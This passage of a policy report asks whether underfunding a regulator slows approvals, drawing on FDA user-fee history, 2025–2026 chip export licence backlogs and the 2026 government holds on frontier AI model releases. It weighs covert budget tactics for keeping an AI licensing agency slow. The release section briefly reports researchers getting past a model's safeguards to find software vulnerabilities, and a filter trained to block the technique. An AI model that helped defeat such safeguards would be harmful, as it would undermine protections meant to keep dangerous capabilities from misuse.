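| 1995 | 74 | 140 | 18.7 | 7.9 |
| 1997 | 84 | 148 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| 1999 | 123 | 160 | 13.8 | 6.1 |
| 2001 | 161 | 163 | 14.0 | 6.0 |

Most of the improvement came in the first few years. The FDA's spending from fees nearly doubled between 1997 and 2001, but approval times barely changed overall, and for standard drugs with a new active ingredient they rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001. The FDA had taken on more work in the meantime, including many more meetings with companies before they applied.

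The money also took time to have an effect, because new reviewers needed about two years to become productive. Companies then began to hire away the best of them at double the pay. An underfunded AI agency would probably stay slow for a while after its funding increased, and AI developers could easily outbid it for experienced testers.

The fees also affected the FDA's other work. To keep them, the agency had to protect its spending on drug review, so food safety, medical devices and other programmes received a smaller share of its budget. Until 2002 it could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. An AI agency that relied on similar fees might review new models quickly but neglect the ones already in use. GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.10 percent in the eight years before the law to 3.47 percent in the eight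 years after, a change too small to show that hurried reviewers had lowered their standards.

### More staff or a new source of money

The fee law paid for more reviewers, but it also made the FDA dependent on the companies it regulated. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tried to separate these effects in *Approval Times for New Drugs*. They studied 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, including those the FDA had not approved.

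Their statistical models estimated how approval time varied with the number of staff at the FDA's drug centre, allowing for differences between companies and between diseases, and for a steady trend over time. Approval took 3.3 months less for every 100 extra staff. The amount of staff funding appeared to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies.

In his notes on the study in *Commands and Estimates*, Carpenter reports savings of about 2.4 to 6 months for every 100 staff, depending on the model. He also stresses that the study is observational, so it cannot fully separate the effect of extra staff from the effects of other changes at the FDA in the same years.

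A rough check suggests that the estimate of 3.3 months saved per 100 additional staff may give staff some of the credit for other improvements. By Olson's count, the drug centre gained 372 employees between 1992 and 2000. At that rate, they would account for a saving of about 12 months, nearly all of the fall in standard approval times. Yet approvals were already getting faster before the FDA had hired anyone with fee money.

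*STATA log file for Time-Varying Covariates (TVC) Duration Model Estimations* (2004), a follow-up analysis on Carpenter's website, accounts for changes in staff numbers while each drug was under review. In a version that also included the fee law, 100 extra staff were associated with approval times about 9 percent shorter. The law's separate effect was not statistically significant, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent shorter to 21 percent longer, so the law could still have had a large effect apart from the staff it paid for.

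Olson found that before the 1992 user-fee law, the drug centre's growth had gone with slower reviews, and that the law reduced review times by about a third even after she allowed for budgets, staff and workload. She thought the FDA sped up because it had to report its performance to Congress and could lose the fees if it did badly. Her analysis used yearly averages from 1971 to 1998, which gave her only 28 data points, very few for separating the law's effect from that of the hiring it paid for. Carpenter's study is better evidence on staffing because it follows individual applications, but it does not rule out her explanation. If Olson is right, a well-funded AI agency could still be slow as long as its funding did not depend on its speed.

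GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) shows the earlier improvement. Average approval time fell from 33 months for applications filed in 1987 to 19 months for those filed in 1992. Part of that drop could be an illusion, because the slowest applications from 1992 were still waiting when GAO collected its data. But the share that the FDA approved within two years also rose, from 23 to 39 percent, and that measure avoids the problem. Some of the later applications may have benefited from the first fee money.

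Applications had also fallen, from 142 in 1987 to 103 in 1992. GAO did not credit the shorter queue for the faster approvals, but it probably helped, because when an agency is near capacity, losing a quarter of its applications can shorten the wait as much as a large increase in staff.

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, tried to allow for the earlier trend. Using data on 662 approved drugs, they estimated that without the fee laws, approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. They actually fell to 14.2, so Berndt and colleagues credited the laws with about two-thirds of the improvement. This is consistent with Carpenter's result, since the laws worked partly by paying for staff. Together the studies are good evidence that thin staffing had caused much of the delay, though none of them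 establishes exactly how much.

### Large companies waited less

The backlog delayed some companies more than others. GAO found that the most experienced applicants got approvals four months faster than others, after allowing for the type of drug. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues examined 766 new drugs in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004). They attributed the advantage mainly to FDA reviewers knowing the larger companies from earlier applications and favouring the first companies to bring out drugs for a disease.

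Fees may have reduced the advantage of larger and more experienced companies. Olson compared drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 with those approved in the next three years. Before the fee law, these companies got faster reviews, but afterwards their size and experience made no clear difference.

For AI, thin funding could therefore slow new developers more than the leading ones, whose staff would already know the agency's testers. Underfunding would then do the least to delay the companies that advocates most want to slow. Those companies might tolerate a queue for a while if it held back their competitors.

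### Keeping fees out of an AI law

Drug companies took decades to accept fees, partly because nobody had shown that the FDA could keep the money and use it to speed up reviews. AI developers can point to a programme that Congress has renewed repeatedly. A month's delay to a leading model would probably cost them far more than $10 million, which would make fees even harder to keep out of the law.

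Advocates could make a respectable argument against fees without mentioning delay. People who care about drug safety have long worried about an agency that depends on industry money. In 2007 a former FDA commissioner asked a panel of other former commissioners whether they would prefer fees or an equal appropriation, and all of them chose the appropriation. That same year, 22 drug-safety experts signed an open letter calling for Congress to fund the FDA fully.

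But those critics wanted public money to replace the companies' fees. An advocate who opposed both fees and a larger appropriation would have trouble explaining how the agency was supposed to do its job. Reporters and developers' lobbyists would probably conclude that the advocate wanted the agency to be slow.

A less conspicuous method would be to charge fees but send them to the Treasury, which was the normal federal practice before 1992. The agency would appear to have a source of income but could not spend it. Drug companies noticed this problem in 1985, when they complained that their fees would disappear into the federal debt, and large AI developers would be just as likely to notice it.

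Drug companies wanted the triggers in the 1992 law so that Congress could not use fees as an excuse to cut the FDA's budget. But in an AI law, a similar trigger would also let appropriators stop the fees without mentioning them. If they cut the agency's own appropriation below the protected level, the agency would lose the right to collect fees from applicants.

A trigger could pass as protection for the taxpayer or the industry, so it would be easier to defend than an open ban on fees. Applicants would still notice the cut as soon as the agency stopped billing them. They could then ask the same appropriators to restore a fairly small sum, and argue convincingly that this would release much larger payments at no cost to the public, so the cut would last only as long as appropriators were willing to defend it in public.

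### The fee programme in 2026

Fees have become a permanent part of drug regulation. By 2006 they paid for more than half of the FDA's drug review, and the fee for a single application reached almost $900,000 in 2007. Congress has renewed the fee programme six times since 1992, according to the trade group BIO (2026).

Each renewal normally lasts five years. The current law expires at the end of September 2027, and the FDA cannot charge drug companies after that unless Congress passes another. If an AI fee programme expired on a similar schedule, advocates could regularly try to end the fees by blocking a renewal bill, which is usually easier than passing a bill.

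Drug companies and the FDA held 127 sessions to negotiate the next renewal of the fee program, Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026*. The FDA (2026) confirmed in May that the talks had ended. In August it published the proposed terms for budget years 2028 to 2032, and it took public comments until 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Congress will decide the final wording, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes.

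The Trump administration used the negotiations to pursue its trade policy. The FDA had wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran a drug's first human trials overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported in April that the industry appeared to have replaced the penalty with a $2 million fee reduction for companies that ran those trials in the United States.

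Congress could still hold up the bill. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) predicted that politicians would be tempted to use such an important bill as a bargaining chip. Because a lapse would hurt drug companies quickly, politicians could demand something in return for preventing one. The same quick harm makes a deliberate, lasting lapse unlikely.

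Fees have not protected the FDA from losing staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before, and that the shortage was affecting drug companies. A fee-funded AI agency could also run short of reviewers, and its applicants could not fix that by offering more money if the government was unwilling to hire.

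## AI chip export licences: staff losses and delay in 2025 and 2026

The United States already licenses one part of the AI business, the export of advanced chips. Companies may need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, to ship them to China, the Gulf states and some other countries. The bureau has lost about a fifth of its staff since 2024, and many exporters have waited months for an answer. There is no sign that anyone planned this to slow AI, and the White House wanted to sell more American chips abroad. The backlog is evidence of how a staff shortage affects a licensing office, but not of whether advocates could create and control such a shortage.

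### How a chip gets permission to leave

The bureau controls goods that have both civilian and military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) explains that the government restricts exports of advanced chips partly because they could help China build military systems that use AI. In 2025 the bureau began to require a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip, which had not needed one before.

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* sets out the timetable. The bureau has nine days to do a first review of an application. It can then send the application to other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend a decision. Committees of officials settle disagreements. The bureau must decide the case or refer it to the president within 90 days, although the count pauses in a few situations, such as when the bureau is waiting for information from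 the applicant.

As with gun rights, the default answer is "no", so exporters cannot ship just because the bureau misses its deadline.

### How much slower the bureau became

TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of an April 2026 Bloomberg report, gives the fullest account of the staff losses. The bureau's head count had fallen by 101 people, or 19 percent, since 2024. The branch that reviews applications and writes the rules had lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences.

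The branch was already stretched. GAO found that it had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the applications it processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. The bureau had no long-term plan for how many staff it would need.

The table combines official averages with figures that the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, collected from its members.

| Period | Licences covered | Average processing time |
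|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | All | 38 days |
| 2024 | All | 60 days |
| First half of 2025 | Chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK | 76 days |
| 2025 | All | 62 days |

The 76-day and 38-day figures that news reports often compare cover different kinds of licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives the official averages for 2024 and 2025, which rose mostly before the staff left. The queue formula used for drug review would predict a much longer wait after a busy office lost a fifth of its reviewers, but the official average rose by only two days.

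That average probably leaves out much of the delay, because it excludes applications that the bureau has not finished. In August 2025 an American official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

The bureau processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, 20 percent fewer than in fiscal 2023. Two of Bloomberg's sources said the number processed fell by roughly 25 percent during 2025. Another source, who defended the bureau, said that companies had filed 15 percent fewer applications that year and that a 43-day government shutdown had slowed the work. If the 25 and 15 percent figures are right, and the bureau had kept up with applications in 2024, it would have fallen about seven weeks further behind in 2025.

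Companies reported much longer waits in two surveys. In the CSIS survey, from early 2026, 56 percent said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. Zheng (2026) reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that in July the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, found that 31 percent had licences pending for one to two years. Each survey had only 31 respondents, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The surveys are therefore poor evidence of the typical wait, though they are good evidence that some exporters waited a very long time.

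### Departures, personal review and unsettled policy

The delays began in February 2025, when the new administration put licence applications on hold during a policy review, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). The acting under secretary, who appeared to know little about export controls, asked to examine many of the applications himself, Export Compliance Daily reported in *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Some processing resumed late that month, but Bloomberg found that an instruction to suspend licensing was still in effect in March.

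Jeffrey Kessler took over as under secretary that month. His predecessors rarely dealt with individual applications, but according to Bloomberg's sources he insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence. The bureau handles more than a hundred a day, so spending five minutes on each would take him more than eight hours, although he now has software that speeds up the checks. The sources said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also often demanded the final decision. The bureau's defender called the account of Lutnick's role false and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

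Hiring more reviewers would do little to speed up an application that is waiting for the under secretary. An AI agency with plenty of testers could have the same delay if its director insisted on approving every licence personally.

Such delays also favour companies with connections, much as the FDA's backlog favoured drug companies that its reviewers already knew. TTNews reports that when companies complained, Kessler told them to call him to get a licence approved. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal ties to bureau officials just to learn where their applications stood.

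Some applications waited because the government had not settled its policy. In May 2025 the administration said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on where companies could export AI chips, but it did not replace the rule for another 18 months. Companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the last step while officials waited for guidance from the bureau's leaders. Exporters whose main markets included China reported a median wait of 210 days, against 135 days for the others. There were only seven companies without China as a main market, but their waits were also well over the legal limit, so the dispute over China policy probably does not explain all of the delay.

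The available figures do not separate the effect of the departures from the effects of personal review and unsettled policy. The departures probably made both worse, because the bureau had fewer experienced people to write rules or prepare cases for Kessler. Officials also had to run tariff investigations and, from late February 2026, deal with the war in Iran.

The administration says it deliberately made review stricter. In its annual report, the bureau accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications, including more than 2,100 for companies on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist. From April to December 2025 the bureau granted only 16 new licences for such companies. Some of the delay may result from more careful review, but that would not explain why companies had trouble getting answers about routine exports.

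### More money, but mostly for enforcement

The bureau's budget grew while licensing slowed. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, about a tenth of the bureau's funding. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to how the office had handled such funds, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Congress then raised the bureau's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, to $235 million, but set most of the increase aside for enforcement.

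The shortage of licensing staff was not visible in the total budget, which suggests a subtler way to underfund an AI licensing agency. Appropriators could give the agency a generous budget but direct most of it to investigators, leaving the licensing office short of reviewers. Developers would still notice the wait, but advocates of this approach could answer their complaints by pointing to the rising total budget.

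The AI policy group ARI instead protested against the $20 million cut in 2025, and in an April 2026 letter it urged Congress to give the bureau the extra $215 million that the president had requested for fiscal 2027 (ARI, 2026). ARI wants strong chip export controls, which require a bureau that can write rules and catch smugglers.

### What waited and what did not

Nvidia's sales to China were the best-known case. In July 2025 the company said the government had assured it of licences for the H20 chip. Two weeks later the bureau had issued none, and billions of dollars of orders were waiting.

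The H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, followed a similar course. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* reported that Nvidia had sold none to China months after the White House cleared the sales, and blamed the bureau's delays. Kessler confirmed in July 2026 that Chinese companies had bought some, but said there had been "very few shipments" compared with the licences authorised, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). By then, something other than licensing delays must have been holding back many of the sales.

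Exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were slow partly because officials had to negotiate each case. Tom's Hardware reports that buyers had to match their chip purchases with investment in the United States. The bureau later gave G42, an Emirati AI company, access to advanced chips without a licence, as Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Officials who can waive a licence requirement can let a favoured applicant skip any backlog, so advocates of slower AI would want a licensing law to limit exemptions.

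The 76-day average shows that allies also had to wait. The bureau's defender told Bloomberg that chips going to allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist.

American developers could still buy chips for data centres at home during the backlog, because those purchases did not need an export licence. But the backlog could still affect some research inside the United States, because a company needs a licence to share certain technology or source code with a foreign employee, even in an American office. About a third of the companies in the US-China Business Council survey reported delays with these licences, and some had trouble recruiting foreign staff or assigning them to research projects. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly applied export controls to two Anthropic models (S&P Global, 2026), but this was Lutnick's decision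 and was unrelated to the backlog.

Foreign suppliers gained some of the business. In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of companies said they had lost business or contracts because of licence delays. In the US-China Business Council survey, 73 percent reported losing sales to Chinese competitors. An American AI developer waiting for a licence could also lose customers to a foreign model if a comparable one were available.

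Some sellers allegedly avoided the licence altogether. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Smuggling like this is hard to blame on the backlog, because even a fast agency would have refused many sales to China.

Enforcement may also have had a gap. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance stating that sales of high-end AI chips to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies required a licence. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that American companies may have been making such sales for more than a year.

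### Complaints from both sides

The Semiconductor Industry Association told the Commerce Department that the delays hurt American companies and went against the administration's own goals. CSIS recommended hiring more licensing officers, letting career staff decide routine cases and having an outside body check whether the bureau met its deadlines. The White House defended what its spokesman called a "nimble and hands-on approach".

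People who wanted tougher controls also complained about the bureau. In her letter, Warren demanded an explanation for the slow licences and pointed out that the bureau had added no names to the Entity List since October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. The bureau had reportedly refused to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Trade talks with China may explain this better than the staff losses do, since the administration suspended a related rule as part of a truce with Beijing. Even so, the bureau both approves exports and writes the restrictions, and a shortage of experts can slow both. An underfunded AI agency might be as slow to act against a dangerous model as to approve a safe one.

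By November the main criticism from within the government was that the bureau had been too slow to restrict exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department and several others had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on an export control list, but that the decision belonged to Commerce (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Critics had accused Megaspeed of illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China. The company said there was no evidence of this.

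*Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Kessler in December of helping Nvidia get around the controls. The Commerce Department rejected the accusation and said penalties for export violations had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

The bureau's work is also about to grow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule due to take effect on 19 November, formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips exported to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that file reports. It also restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.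 The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would nearly double the bureau's funding, to $450 million. According to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, the request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, but only 38 engineers to help with licence decisions and technical testimony.

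## Frontier model releases in 2026: a small testing agency and decisions made elsewhere

In June 2026 the US government used its export powers to take two of Anthropic's AI models off the market, and later that month it persuaded OpenAI to hold back a new release. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, had a budget of about $10 million a year and no power to approve or block anything. Both episodes show how releases went when the testing agency was short of money but developers did not legally need its approval.

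### The delays of June and July

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the programme and need only consult the Commerce Department. A withdrawn draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to TNW's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the signed order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

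A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version. Officials gave no specific reason in their letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

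The department acted after Amazon researchers reported that they had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

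OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but two White House offices asked it to begin with a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI started with 20 partners and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". The company got the go-ahead on 7 July and released the model to the public two days later.

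| Model | Restriction | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No access for anyone | 12 to 26 June | 14 days |
| Fable 5 | No access for anyone | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Selected partners only | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |

The government's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and Anthropic needed another day to restore access. All of these delays were short compared with the two years or more that approval of a typical new drug took in the 1980s.

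The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Officials presented the text to companies at a meeting but did not let them photograph it, so developers have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, which customers can use but not download. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it does not clearly define which models are advanced enough to be covered. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

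Companies kept releasing frontier models anyway. By 9 September, OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable to government customers, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

### Why critics called it licensing

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, had argued when Trump signed the order that it would work as an involuntary licensing system. By late June he thought events had proved him right. In *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional, he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission.

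The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. Officials were deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could use it. They had also shown with Anthropic what they could do to a company, which made it risky for OpenAI to refuse a request two weeks later.

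The libertarian Cato Institute opposes formal licensing for AI but considers this arrangement worse in some ways. The FDA works under a law that defines its powers, and it has to give technical reasons for its decisions, which companies can challenge. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over an unpublished standard.

Developers also have reasons to take part besides threats. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government's test for covered models is classified, so a developer can learn whether its model qualifies only by coming forward. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, which could give a cooperative company an advantage.

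A White House official rejected reports that OpenAI had received a green light, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

That describes the law accurately for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to a request, but not for Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted his announcement that "a license is no longer required" to export either version or share it with foreigners. The government had therefore actually required a licence for 18 days. According to DW, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose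 the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity to the government.

The executive order allows a developer to release its model if it hears nothing from the government, but in practice, developers that wanted to avoid Anthropic's experience had good reason after June to wait for a signal.

### CAISI's money and standing

CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026. That is about an eighth of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, because it counts a $10 million federal technology loan spread over two years, which raises CAISI's budget to $15 million. The British institute also has more than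 three times the staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on their new models listed several vulnerabilities that the British testers had found and none from CAISI.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's 2025 AI plan assigned to it. A version limited to basic tests and standards would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the president requested for fiscal 2027. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, even if it spent nothing on computing. None of these estimates covers a licensing system, whose staff would also have to write formal decisions and defend them in court.

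CAISI lacked stable leadership as well as money. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it resume, arguing that its public work on flaws in Chinese models had helped American companies avoid them (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By November officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would let politicians alter the centre's findings,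 while others thought it might bring it more influence and money.

### How officials decided without the agency

CAISI did not become a bottleneck. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally imposed the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Commerce Secretary Lutnick apparently had less influence than some of the others. Wiles and Bessent later pressed his department to help Anthropic restore access. The head of CAISI attended technical meetings, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their results had little effect on the decision.

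CAISI did more on GPT-5.6, testing the model before its public release while Altman negotiated with Lutnick and Bessent. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the process (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). A larger team might have finished the tests sooner, but the whole process took less than two weeks, and senior officials could have ended it at any time because no law required them to wait for the results.

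Developers also made up for some of the centre's shortages. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the testers' questions. Anthropic promised government evaluators significant computing power and staff to work alongside them. Such help serves the same purpose as a user fee, but no money passes through the Treasury. Advocates who wanted to keep an AI licensing agency slow would have to forbid donated staff and equipment as well as fees.

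Appropriators would also have to stop the administration from moving other money to CAISI. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose main research account holds about $1.1 billion a year. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70 percent of that, or nine times what IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to run tests for them or lend it employees. A low appropriation for CAISI would not prevent any of this, so appropriators would need a rider that covered all of it.

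The government could also give the testing to another agency. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA already has a key role in the voluntary programme and that its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models. Under the August framework, officials from several parts of the administration review each model, so advocates of slower AI could not stall the process by cutting one office's budget.

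A licensing law could change this by requiring one specific agency's approval. An unfunded agency would then block every release, even if the White House wanted the models on sale. But if the law gave the power of approval to the Commerce Secretary, the Secretary could bypass CAISI, as the Attorney General bypassed ATF on gun rights. A Commerce Secretary who had personally negotiated over Fable 5 would probably see no problem with doing that.

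### Would the answer have been "no"?

By contrast, Ball argued that officials with neither a safety standard nor expert advice cannot tell whether a model is safe, so they will refuse every request to release one. If he was right, underfunding the agency would slow releases even more than a queue would, because officials would refuse new models until somebody rebuilt their expertise.

Lutnick approved Fable 5 on 30 June, and OpenAI got approval a week later. The government had not yet published a standard, and the August framework was unfinished. Officials negotiated each case with the developer, which changed its model or safeguards and promised to cooperate in future.

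Ball also understated the expertise available. He cited reports that CAISI's staff had been ordered to stop work and could not talk to other agencies for much of the crisis. But Transformer's sources said the centre continued testing, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and found them extremely strong. The centre, though small and with little influence, could give officials some grounds for saying "yes".

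His argument might hold better for junior reviewers than for cabinet members. A reviewer who approves a model that later helps criminals could lose their job, but few people would blame them for a delay. Lutnick and Bessent also had to consider the companies' complaints and America's position in AI. The developers in these two cases were large enough to get those officials' attention, while a small company might have heard nothing for months.

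Ball was describing officials who were free to say "yes" but afraid to. A statute like the Hawley–Blumenthal proposal might also bar officials from approving a model that nobody had tested. The underfunding strategy depends on such a rule, with no power for a secretary to waive it.

### Who asked for more money

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors the bill to put the centre into law, thought it would eventually need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His bill authorizes $20 million. He offered an amendment to raise that to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior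 Democrat, said she would have supported the increase.

Transformer gives another reason for the lower figure. A House rule bars bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and the ceiling for CAISI was $20 million. The committee, which also writes spending bills, could therefore limit the centre's authorized budget as well as its actual one. There is no sign that it set the ceiling to slow AI.

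OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It had already proposed that CAISI rather than the NSA oversee the safety of frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). When announcing the limited release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI objected to government control over access becoming "the long-term default" (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026)). Anthropic wanted a process set by statute in which the government could block unsafe models on technical grounds.

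These companies would be better off with a well-funded civilian agency than bargaining with several cabinet members at once. They would probably notice if advocates of slower AI opposed a funding increase, and would have allies in both parties and the White House.

### Training and internal use

A queue for releases does not stop developers from training new models or using unreleased ones internally. The June order applies to models that a company plans to share with outsiders. While Fable 5 was off the market, the controls did not prevent Anthropic from training a successor.

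Internal use of AI models could affect the pace of AI more than public use does. Ball writes that all the leading developers plan to devote a large share of their computing power to automated AI research, in which their models help to build better ones. A developer waiting for a licence could continue this research, and might have more computing power for it because it would be serving fewer customers. By the time it received the licence, it could be using a much stronger model internally.

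Officials have slightly restricted internal use. The June controls applied to foreigners who worked for Anthropic as well as to its customers. Axios reports that the August framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, but does not say whether these are the company's employees or the government's. If they are the company's, the review could slow research for up to a month.

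Ball's strongest argument that release delays hurt developers is financial. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and a developer recovers much of the cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If this period lasts four months, a company that releases 19 days late while its competitors launch on time loses about a sixth of it. If every developer waits 19 days, each loses much less, because its competitors are late too.

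Long delays to every release could still slow training by reducing the money available for it. Developers and their investors are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services worldwide. Ball points out that nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve a hundred approved companies. If each release were delayed by a year, investors might finance fewer data centres, and developers would have less computing power for their next models. Delays of two or three weeks are unlikely to have that effect.

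Underfunding the agency to delay release licences is an indirect way to slow training. A developer with rich backers could keep spending while it waited, but a smaller one might run out of money. Advocates who mainly worry about AI improving itself inside a company would need licences to be required for training or for large-scale internal use. A budget cut could stall those licences too, but an agency without staff could not find out what a developer was running in its own data centres.

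Ball also thinks delay can make AI less safe. Developers learn how people get around safeguards partly by watching large numbers of customers use a model, so he argues that Anthropic could have improved Fable 5's protections faster with the model on sale. He worries, too, that if only the government and a few large companies can use the best models, they will gain power that the public cannot see or check. A release queue would create roughly that situation while it lasted.

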